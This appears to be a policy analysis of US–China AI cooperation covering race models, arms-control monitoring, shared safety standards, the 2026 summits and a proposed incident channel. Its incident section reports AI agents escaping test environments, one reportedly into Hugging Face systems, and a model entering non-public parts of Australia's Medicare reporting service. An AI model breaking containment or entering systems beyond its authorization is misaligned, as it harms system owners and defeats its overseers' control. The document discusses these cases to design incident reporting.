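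Information matters differently when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. The further the leading company moves ahead of that research, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Broadly, both companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, while either outcome is possible at intermediate levels of risk. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them, because one that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

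*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result. When the risk is high, companies would stop if their rivals stopped. But if they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up. Both models describe companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think theirs might apply to the United States and China. Together with the earlier models, they suggest that having less information can make an unrestrained race safer but also make restraint harder to agree on. Cooperation requires restraint, so the loss of information probably harms it.

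A leading country can also bargain with its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is moderate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar exchange, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons can receive help with civilian nuclear technology. A split removes much of what the leader could offer. To make such an agreement, Washington would have to reverse part of the split by licensing chips or research that it now withholds.

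### Enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not to help an attack

Monitoring can itself prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two rivals seldom limit their weapons when doing so could save money and keep the same balance of power. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a country could prove its good faith by opening every site to inspectors.

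They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack, or to build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will work, even though both countries would be better off with a deal.

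The minimum needed for cooperation depends on how tempting cheating is and how easily outsiders can see it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers.

How much inspection a state will accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who checked for banned weapons could also learn how to overthrow him. Better techniques can make more inspection acceptable. During talks on the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States dropped its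 demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" and devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. But they examined only a handful of cases, so their findings show that the trade-off has mattered in very expensive races, not that it caused most failures to control arms.

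A split would probably raise the minimum amount of monitoring that an AI agreement needs. More hostility makes cheating more tempting, and governments would need inspections to recover some of the information suppliers used to have. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. That is especially difficult for AI, because the same data center can serve both.

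A split's effect on the maximum amount of inspection a state can safely accept is less clear. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites in open societies than at sites run by the military. If a split moves AI training into facilities that also do military work, inspectors would see more that could help an attack. Different hardware might help a little, since American developers could copy less of what an American inspector saw in a Huawei data center. But the inspector could still learn where the center is vulnerable.

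### What the models leave out

The race models treat hostility, the lead and each side's knowledge as separate quantities, but a split can change all of them at once. Chip controls may widen the lead, anger Beijing and push Chinese training out of sight. Armstrong and colleagues' equations also leave out distillation, which makes the laggard's capability depend partly on the leader's.

Nobody can measure *d* or *e* for the United States and China, so the 75 percent is an illustration, not a forecast. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size, but even the direction depends on assumptions, such as that precautions always slow a developer down. That may not hold, because customers pay for reliable products and shared safety research could make precautions cheaper. A split would make that sharing harder, and the formula doesn't include this effect.

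In the basic race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's tests add to the danger. Both sides then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Two ecosystems that each run risky experiments are closer to this case than to the basic model.

Most of these models have only two players, with no third countries. They can also make governments' choices much simpler than they really are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but it lets governments choose only between a complete pause and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Real governments can slow down selectively, and they have to persuade companies, legislators and voters to go along.

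Domestic politics can make cooperation easier as well as harder. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes a book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. A model that assumes fixed players and fixed hostility cannot show when such an opportunity will arise.

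## Shared safety standards

The race models reduce a developer's caution to a single number, but regulators need something more specific. A safety standard is a document that states which systems it covers, how to test them, which results are acceptable and what happens if a system fails. For example, a standard on biological risk might cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, require testers to ask each model a set of questions about making a virus more contagious, and forbid release if the answers are too useful. A standard has no force until a law, a contract or a developer's public promise adopts it.

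Two countries' standards can relate to each other in four ways:

- Under one common standard, both countries apply the same text, and a developer tests its model once.
- Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own text but accepts tests done under the other's.
- Parallel standards are separate texts that happen to ask for much the same thing. The developer tests twice, and either government can change its text alone.
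- Incompatible standards make demands that no single model can satisfy, because one text requires what the other forbids.

Mutual recognition depends on trust between testers. American and European regulators largely accept each other's aircraft certificates, but after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the European agency insisted on its own review. A common standard needs a body to write and update it. Parallel standards don't need trust or a shared body, so they are the form of agreement rivals are most likely to reach.

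### What exists in late 2026

China has both a compulsory and a voluntary system for AI safety. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to test their models and register them with the internet regulator. The national standard for these tests calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model must decline at least 95 percent of those it should refuse. Most of the risks the standard lists concern content, including challenges to "core socialist values". Catastrophic risks appear mainly in the voluntary documents. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has issued guidance on similar dangers.

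The United States has no federal law that requires such testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licensing. Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

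The EU's AI Act sets the strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese company.

The closest thing to a common standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages AI. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which includes American and Chinese experts, published it in 2023. To be certified, a company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. The standard doesn't define which capabilities are too dangerous to release, which may be one reason so many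 countries could accept it.

| Standard | Who must follow it | Severe risks named | Compute threshold | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's model registration | Services open to the Chinese public | Mainly harmful or forbidden content | None | No public launch |
| US executive order | Volunteers | Mainly cyberattacks | Not the main test | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | 10^26 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
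| EU AI Act and code | Providers in the EU market | The same, plus harmful manipulation | 10^25 | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations seeking a certificate | None in particular | None | No certificate |

### Where they agree

Governments that disagree about most of AI policy worry about similar disasters. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security-policy institute, lists four: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape their operators' control. The Shanghai framework, California's law and the European code all include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk omits manipulation, perhaps because American free-speech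 law makes persuasion hard to regulate.

The article also finds a rough consensus that a model deserves extra scrutiny at around 10^26 operations. It cites South Korea's AI law, a tier in TC260's framework and the Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June. South Korea's law is in force, but TC260's framework is guidance and the American bill is a draft, so the examples are better evidence that officials think alike than that developers face the same duties.

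The European threshold is one-tenth of California's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed risky under EU rules but would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The higher threshold is also becoming outdated, since Kaplan's figures imply that a rule based on it alone would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. GCSP's article proposes a band of 10^26 to 10^27 operations combined with evidence of unusual capabilities, and regular reviews as algorithms improve. That would help, but it would depend on capability tests, which the countries have not agreed on. Outsiders would also need a way to check how much compute a developer had used.

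The Chinese and American approaches to political content are incompatible. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing center evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and counted repeating Chinese official narratives as a flaw. Chinese rules penalize a model that contradicts those narratives, so no single model could satisfy both. The two governments agree on requests for help with a pathogen, which both want the model to refuse.

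### What the Shenzhen meeting agreed

American statements about joint safety rules changed repeatedly during 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said he and Xi had discussed working together on guardrails for biological, nuclear and cyber risks, according to *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. On 24 September he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes his explanation, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Days later the two governments agreed on the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

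Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit. The summit ended with a document called the Shenzhen Outlook and no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Press reports attributed three positions on AI to the meeting and the summit.

The report of "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that he said the two leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase does not appear in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi asks both countries to strengthen communication, guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for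 cooperation, but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The report of an agreement on military decisions comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in two ways in the same interview. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break the first rule but comply with the second. Xinhua's account mentions Xi's general wish for human control but no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither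 side has explained how the arrangement would work.

Trump's rejection of global AI rules is the best documented of the three because he stated it publicly at the summit. EconoTimes reports that he opposed worldwide regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. That leaves room for a bilateral deal, though Trump has not said what he would accept in one.

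China's silence does not prove that the Americans invented an agreement, since official accounts of summits often concentrate on what the host said. But an earlier promise had firmer support, because in November 2024 both governments reported that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's reports of Chinese consent also need some caution. In September it said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), yet Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

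The Shenzhen meeting produced no text that a developer or an army could follow. New American limits on renting chips took effect the same day. They did not stop Trump and Xi from discussing safety, although they may have discouraged anything more detailed. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The case for parallel safety work

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the two governments should stop treating a binding agreement as the immediate goal. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, instead proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and officials would meet to exchange methods and explain their rules.

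He thinks the two countries can learn from each other. American researchers have more experience of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Chinese regulators have spent four years running compulsory registration and updating technical standards, which in his view did not dramatically slow innovation. He does not want the United States to copy China's controls on speech, but thinks it could learn from China's registration and standards systems.

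The exchange would also tell each government more about its rival's precautions. A government that knows nothing about them will tend to assume there are none, which strengthens the argument for racing. Sheehan accepts that American officials cannot simply trust Chinese assurances, but he expects detailed conversation to show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Understanding a risk does not guarantee action, as he admits, but it is evidence about what a government might do.

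His firmest condition is that Washington should not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety work, because a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. This argument is convincing for research, where half-hearted effort is easy to disguise, but less so for actions that outsiders can observe. A government that agreed to register every large training run would help whatever its motive, and Stafford and Trager's model of a technology-sharing pact suggests that the leader can sometimes obtain such restraint by sharing its knowledge.

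### Which safety work rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the main danger in Sheehan's proposal, that safety work can help the other side. For each kind of joint work, it considers whether the work would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the country sharing it, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in shared software.

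They apply these questions to four areas. Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about a system, such as how much computation went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including most safety standards. Infrastructure means shared software or computers, and evaluations measure what a model can do.

| Area | Could it strengthen a rival? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a rival abuse it? |
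|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rarely, if both sides already know the facts they are confirming | Yes, through details of chips or data centers | Yes, by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very little, since they record shared knowledge | Little, if the text avoids sensitive subjects | Not directly, but a state can steer the text toward its own interests |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, because general tools have many uses | Sometimes, if it builds on national systems | Yes, through backdoors or misuse of computing power |
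| Evaluations | Yes, if they include ways to draw out a model's full ability | Yes, in fields such as cyberattack | Yes, if testers get privileged access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas, though they do not advise against the other two. Their ratings rest on reasoned judgment rather than measurement. They weighed only risks, so an area that is safe to share could still achieve little.

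Bucknall and colleagues' findings complicate Sheehan's plan, because the tests he most wants to share, those for dangerous capabilities, fall in one of the harder areas for cooperation. A good test has to find the most a model can do, and the techniques that reveal this can also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and now appears in the standing instructions of some models. A test that scores a model's skill at designing pathogens would also give a hostile laboratory a target to work toward.

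Sheehan anticipates part of this problem. He would favor a technique that made a rival's model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and he would move to more general discussion where details were too risky. The two proposals are compatible if officials share what a test must establish, how to report the results and how to check the test's reliability, while each country keeps its methods for drawing out dangerous skills to itself. One such check is whether the test questions leaked into the model's training data, which would inflate its score.

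Countries have shared standards without sharing the secrets those standards protect. They have agreed on ISO requirements for cryptographic equipment while building their own versions. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Tests of AI models' biological or cyber skills may be harder to share without also passing on those skills.

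### When a standard becomes a trade barrier

A safety standard can shut out foreign competitors as well as dangerous products. China's wireless standards are the best-known examples, and they ended differently.

In 2003 China ordered that wireless networking equipment sold there use WAPI, a Chinese system for authentication and encryption. Researchers had broken the encryption in the original Wi-Fi standard two years earlier, so the security concern was real. But the government kept the WAPI algorithm secret and gave it only to a small group of Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of those companies, and they feared disclosing their designs to a competitor. Intel said it would not meet the deadline, three members of President Bush's cabinet protested, and in April 2004 China suspended the requirement. In 2006 ISO members rejected WAPI in favor of a rival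 system developed by engineers based in the United States.

WAPI persisted. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved Wi-Fi phones that also supported it, and manufacturers added it for the Chinese market. The first iPhones officially sold in China had no Wi-Fi.

In 2000 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, accepted China's TD-SCDMA as one of several standards for third-generation (3G) mobile networks. China waited until 2009 to license 3G networks, and many analysts think it did so partly to give its own technology time to mature. It assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the largest operator. Few foreign handsets supported the standard, and China Mobile did not sell the iPhone until 2014. Chinese companies later helped write their preferred technology into LTE, the worldwide 4G standard, and 5G started with one global standard.

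TD-SCDMA shows that approval by an international body does not guarantee compatibility. Bucknall and colleagues describe a related problem in trade law. World Trade Organization rules prioritize international standards over national ones to prevent favoritism, but this lets Chinese authorities impose ITU standards that Chinese companies largely pushed through. They say such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

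The main obstacles in the WAPI case were the secret algorithm and the forced partnership with competitors, more than the existence of a separate Chinese standard. AI rules could create similar obstacles through secret test questions, testers who work for a competitor, or demands that a company hand over its model weights. Some effects are already visible. In 2025, Apple turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones in China, where a foreign model would have had to pass registration. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek to promote American AI over foreign models. The evaluation reported real security weaknesses, but a testing body will struggle to persuade Beijing that its methods are neutral when officials use its results to promote American products.

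The wireless cases also involved a stronger incentive to agree on a common standard than AI does. A phone is useless on a network whose standard it does not support, so incompatibility did serious harm to Chinese consumers and China Mobile and gave them reasons to want a common standard. Chinese and American AI models do not need to connect to each other. Two sets of safety tests mean added expense and delay for developers, but this is a much weaker incentive to merge the tests. The trade split weakens it further, since a company that does not sell in the other country has no reason to complain about its tests. Pressure for compatible rules is more likely to come from the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese developers compete for the same customers.

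### What Singapore and the United Nations can do

Singapore buys AI from both the United States and China and has built testing tools, including Project Moonshot, software for evaluating models. Bucknall and colleagues consider broad frameworks of this kind unlikely to expose sensitive national systems. An international network of government AI safety institutes used Moonshot and a British tool, Inspect, in a pilot testing exercise. China does not belong to that network, so Singapore is one of the few places where the network's methods and Chinese ones can be brought together. In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference at which researchers from both countries helped draw up a shared list of safety research priorities.

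Singapore could do more by acting as a customer. If its regulators accepted one report format from American and Chinese developers, both would have a commercial reason to use it, and other Southeast Asian governments could accept the same reports. That would create something close to a common standard without a US–China treaty. But Singapore has no leading developer of its own and needs American chips, which now require export licenses. Its neutrality would be in doubt if Washington required it to use American tests to get those chips.

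The UN has wider membership but less practical experience. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, as an earlier UN advisory body had recommended. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can summarize evidence but cannot set or enforce standards. It would be most useful if it produced agreed descriptions of dangerous capabilities that national regulators could copy. Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure can distort such scientific reviews, and a panel that the United States opposes is especially vulnerable to accusations of bias.

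China is more comfortable with global bodies. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. A year earlier, China had proposed a world AI cooperation organization based there. American officials could reasonably worry that a body hosted by China would favor Chinese standards. They have less reason to worry about ISO, where American experts already have influence.

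An international standard could affect American developers even without federal support. California's law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. If ISO wrote a good standard on testing for biological risk, companies covered by that law would have to address it.

### Content and institutions

The split has not prevented governments from agreeing on which dangers matter, and the shared list of risks became more specific while the two industries were separating. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, a year after the first major chip controls. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google and others in promising to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of domestic commitments that December.

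A shared standard requires agreement on how to tell when a model has become dangerous, not only on what the dangers are called, and neither government has accepted the other's tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in 2025 that none of the recent models it had tested crossed its red lines. The Commerce Department's evaluation of DeepSeek that year used different tests and emphasized different weaknesses. Someone comparing the two could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the models and how much from the tests.

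The split only partly explains why cooperation through institutions is worse. The United States has also declined to back bodies and statements that its allies support. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed. It voted against the UN panel's appointment, and Trump's rejection of global rules in Shenzhen was not aimed at China alone. An administration with these views would probably have refused a binding global standard even if American funds still owned a third of Chinese AI start-ups.

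The split has done clearer damage to work that requires technical staff to meet. After the United States put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, some American companies held back in standards meetings because they were unsure what they could legally say in front of Huawei's engineers. The Commerce Department issued a rule in 2020 to let them take part, and later broadened it. China's proposed controls on AI exports make a similar allowance for standards work, so both governments evidently want their companies to participate. Investment screening matters much less here, because a company can send engineers to a standards committee regardless of who owns its shares.

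Zhipu's case is more troubling. Washington put the company on the same blacklist in January 2025, eight months after it had signed the safety promise, and Zhipu then missed the February deadline for publishing its framework. Other Chinese signatories missed the deadline too, so the blacklisting may not be the reason. Still, Chinese companies could see that signing had not kept Zhipu off the blacklist.

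Even with little trust, American and Chinese laboratories could usefully each run the same published, low-risk test on the same open-weight model, then compare scores and explain any differences. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in work on the reliability of tests than in sharing ways to draw out dangerous skills. If the scores matched, regulators would have some basis for accepting each other's results on less sensitive risks. The exercise would not settle how to test for pathogen design or cyberattack, where both governments have the strongest reasons to keep their methods secret.

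## Sharing information about AI incidents

A warning about an accident can be useful even to a government that does not accept the sender's safety tests. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It classified near misses separately, as hazards. The definition covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so a model that shuts down a hospital's computers has caused an incident whether or not a criminal directed it. Between rivals, whether the harm was deliberate can matter more than the amount of damage, because a government may forgive an accident but retaliate for an attack.

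Governments and companies share information about incidents for different purposes:

- Crisis notification is an urgent message from one government to another. It should keep the receiver from mistaking an accident for an attack, so it has to arrive within minutes or hours.
- Reporting for learning gives regulators or other developers an account of what failed and why. It can take weeks, because its purpose is to prevent the next failure.
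- Exchange between companies passes on technical details, such as a software flaw or a phrase that defeats a model's safeguards, so that others can repair their own products.

| | What the sender gives away | The trust it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis notification | That something went wrong, and perhaps that an unreleased model exists | The receiver must believe the message |
| Reporting for learning | Weaknesses in its safeguards and testing | The sender must expect no punishment or propaganda in return |
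| Exchange between companies | Details that could help an attacker | The sender must expect the receiver to repair the flaw, not exploit it |

Crisis notification reveals the least information, but it depends on domestic reporting, because a government can't warn anyone about an incident that its companies haven't disclosed. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. China gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. None of these rules requires the authorities to share a report with a rival government.

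### From the Beijing summit to the November deadline

The US–China channel grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirming that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. According to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, the talks still had no agenda in July, but by September two "agent breakouts" had given them one. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, cites a case of this kind as a reason for steady contact. In that case, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into a computing environment at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

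*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the first official US-China talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that threaten national security.

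Both governments announced the result after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. Their texts nearly match, though they use different names for the technology. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither defines an incident. The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, schedules it "in November 2026".

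The Chinese document also records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements could make the relationship more durable (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). But the two governments have not said whether news of a malfunctioning military AI system would go through the military line or the AI channel.

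U.S. and Chinese officials also described the dialogue's purpose differently. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, emphasized joint action against the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). A warning line fits both positions, which may be why the two governments could agree on one.

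In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct line. He said either government could use the line to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

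The November round probably did not take place as a separate meeting. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no date for it. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and officials may count that conversation, including its "minimum guardrails", as the promised exchange. But when Bessent named human control of military decisions among the trip's major achievements in a later CNBC interview, AsiaOne's report of the interview did not mention a dialogue round or the opening of a channel. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a round or a channel.

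### Staffing, thresholds and the duty to respond

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the plan with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. As EconoTimes summarizes his criticism, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. Either side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

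If Washington sends a warning about an AI incident, nothing in the published texts obliges Beijing to acknowledge it, investigate or reply. The two countries addressed a similar problem in September 2015, when they agreed on a cyber dialogue that would meet twice a year and review the "timeliness and quality" of answers to requests for help, with a hotline for disputes, according to the White House text in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015). Ministers met three times by the end of 2016. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the arrangement with a broader dialogue, which met once. The design was sound, but it depended on political meetings that a new administration could drop.

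LaRoche's criticism is weaker as an argument against opening the line before settling the criteria. The 1963 agreement that created the Washington–Moscow hotline provided it "for use in time of emergency" without defining an emergency. The line had been working for eight years before the two governments set a threshold in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

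Decisions about staffing are harder to postpone because someone has to answer the first message. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the American team included White House and State Department officials responsible for technology. Asia Society reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the mismatch arose because Beijing treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialized forum for managing risks.

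The Treasury now leads for the United States. It also chairs CFIUS, runs outbound screening and helped write the November chip rule. Bessent has direct access to the president and deals regularly with China's economic officials, which should help a warning reach someone with authority. But a Chinese official who reports an accident at a Chinese AI company would be giving evidence to the department that restricts investment in such companies. The Treasury could reduce this problem by putting the line in a separate watch office and forbidding its staff to pass warnings to those who write investment rules, though Beijing would have little way to check that they obeyed.

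### Regular contact before a crisis

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact between the American and Chinese governments in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. The post appeared hours before the White House published the September agreement, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal deal on AI. Regular contact matters because officials who have exchanged routine messages for a year know what a normal one looks like, whom to call and how long an answer usually takes.

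Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes modeling the dialogue on the naval and air safety talks that the two countries' militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. It concludes that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful.

The record of US–China military contact only partly supports them. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours. In August 2022, Beijing canceled the maritime talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The maritime talks resumed in 2024, and the existing format probably made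 that easier. But Beijing has used silence to show displeasure, and it could do the same with the AI channel unless both sides treat answering it as a technical duty.

### A model inside a government system

The Medicare case would test such a channel. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The service publishes figures from Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed.

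If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry server instead, a warning would have had to pass through several hands:

1. OpenAI would have to notice the intrusion and tell the US government. California's reporting duty probably wouldn't force it to, because that duty covers mainly deaths, injuries and events that raise the risk of a catastrophe.
2. The Treasury would have to decide whether the incident was "serious". Judged by the damage, it was minor. Judged by how an American program inside a government computer would look in Beijing, it was not.
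3. The message would need to give the time, the server and the addresses the model used, and to confirm that the access had stopped.
4. Chinese technicians would compare those details with their own logs, and officials would decide whether to believe the explanation.

An intelligence agency could use the same warning as a cover story. But a spy who has entered a system undetected loses that access by admitting it, so a warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is good evidence of an accident. The same warning sent a week after the Chinese discovered the intrusion would be weak evidence. This is a strong reason to set a short reporting deadline and to require reports of any unauthorized entry into the other government's systems, however little the model took.

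The drawback of such a low threshold is that the sender reveals it has an unreleased model that can get past access restrictions, and repeated warnings would show which laboratories have trouble containing their agents. The two sides could limit what they reveal by leaving the model's name and methods out of the message. They could also send minor cases in a weekly batch to keep the urgent line clear.

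### An attack with no clear origin

In the Medicare case, the developer knew whose model it was. But if an AI agent stopped the cranes at a Chinese port, it might be running on rented servers in Malaysia and using a Chinese open-weight model that an American start-up had modified. Its operator could be a criminal, a foreign military or a careless customer whose agent misinterpreted its task.

Bessent's description of the channel fits this case badly, because it assumes that a government knows when its own models are involved. Neither government would know here, so neither would send a warning, and the port's government would have to ask. The United States and Russia planned for such questions in 2013, when they agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centers for cyber incidents. Security Magazine explains that either side could ask about an incident that seemed to come from the other's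 territory. The centers dated from 1987 and had staff on duty around the clock in the State Department and the Russian defense ministry, according to the joint statement archived by The American Presidency Project.

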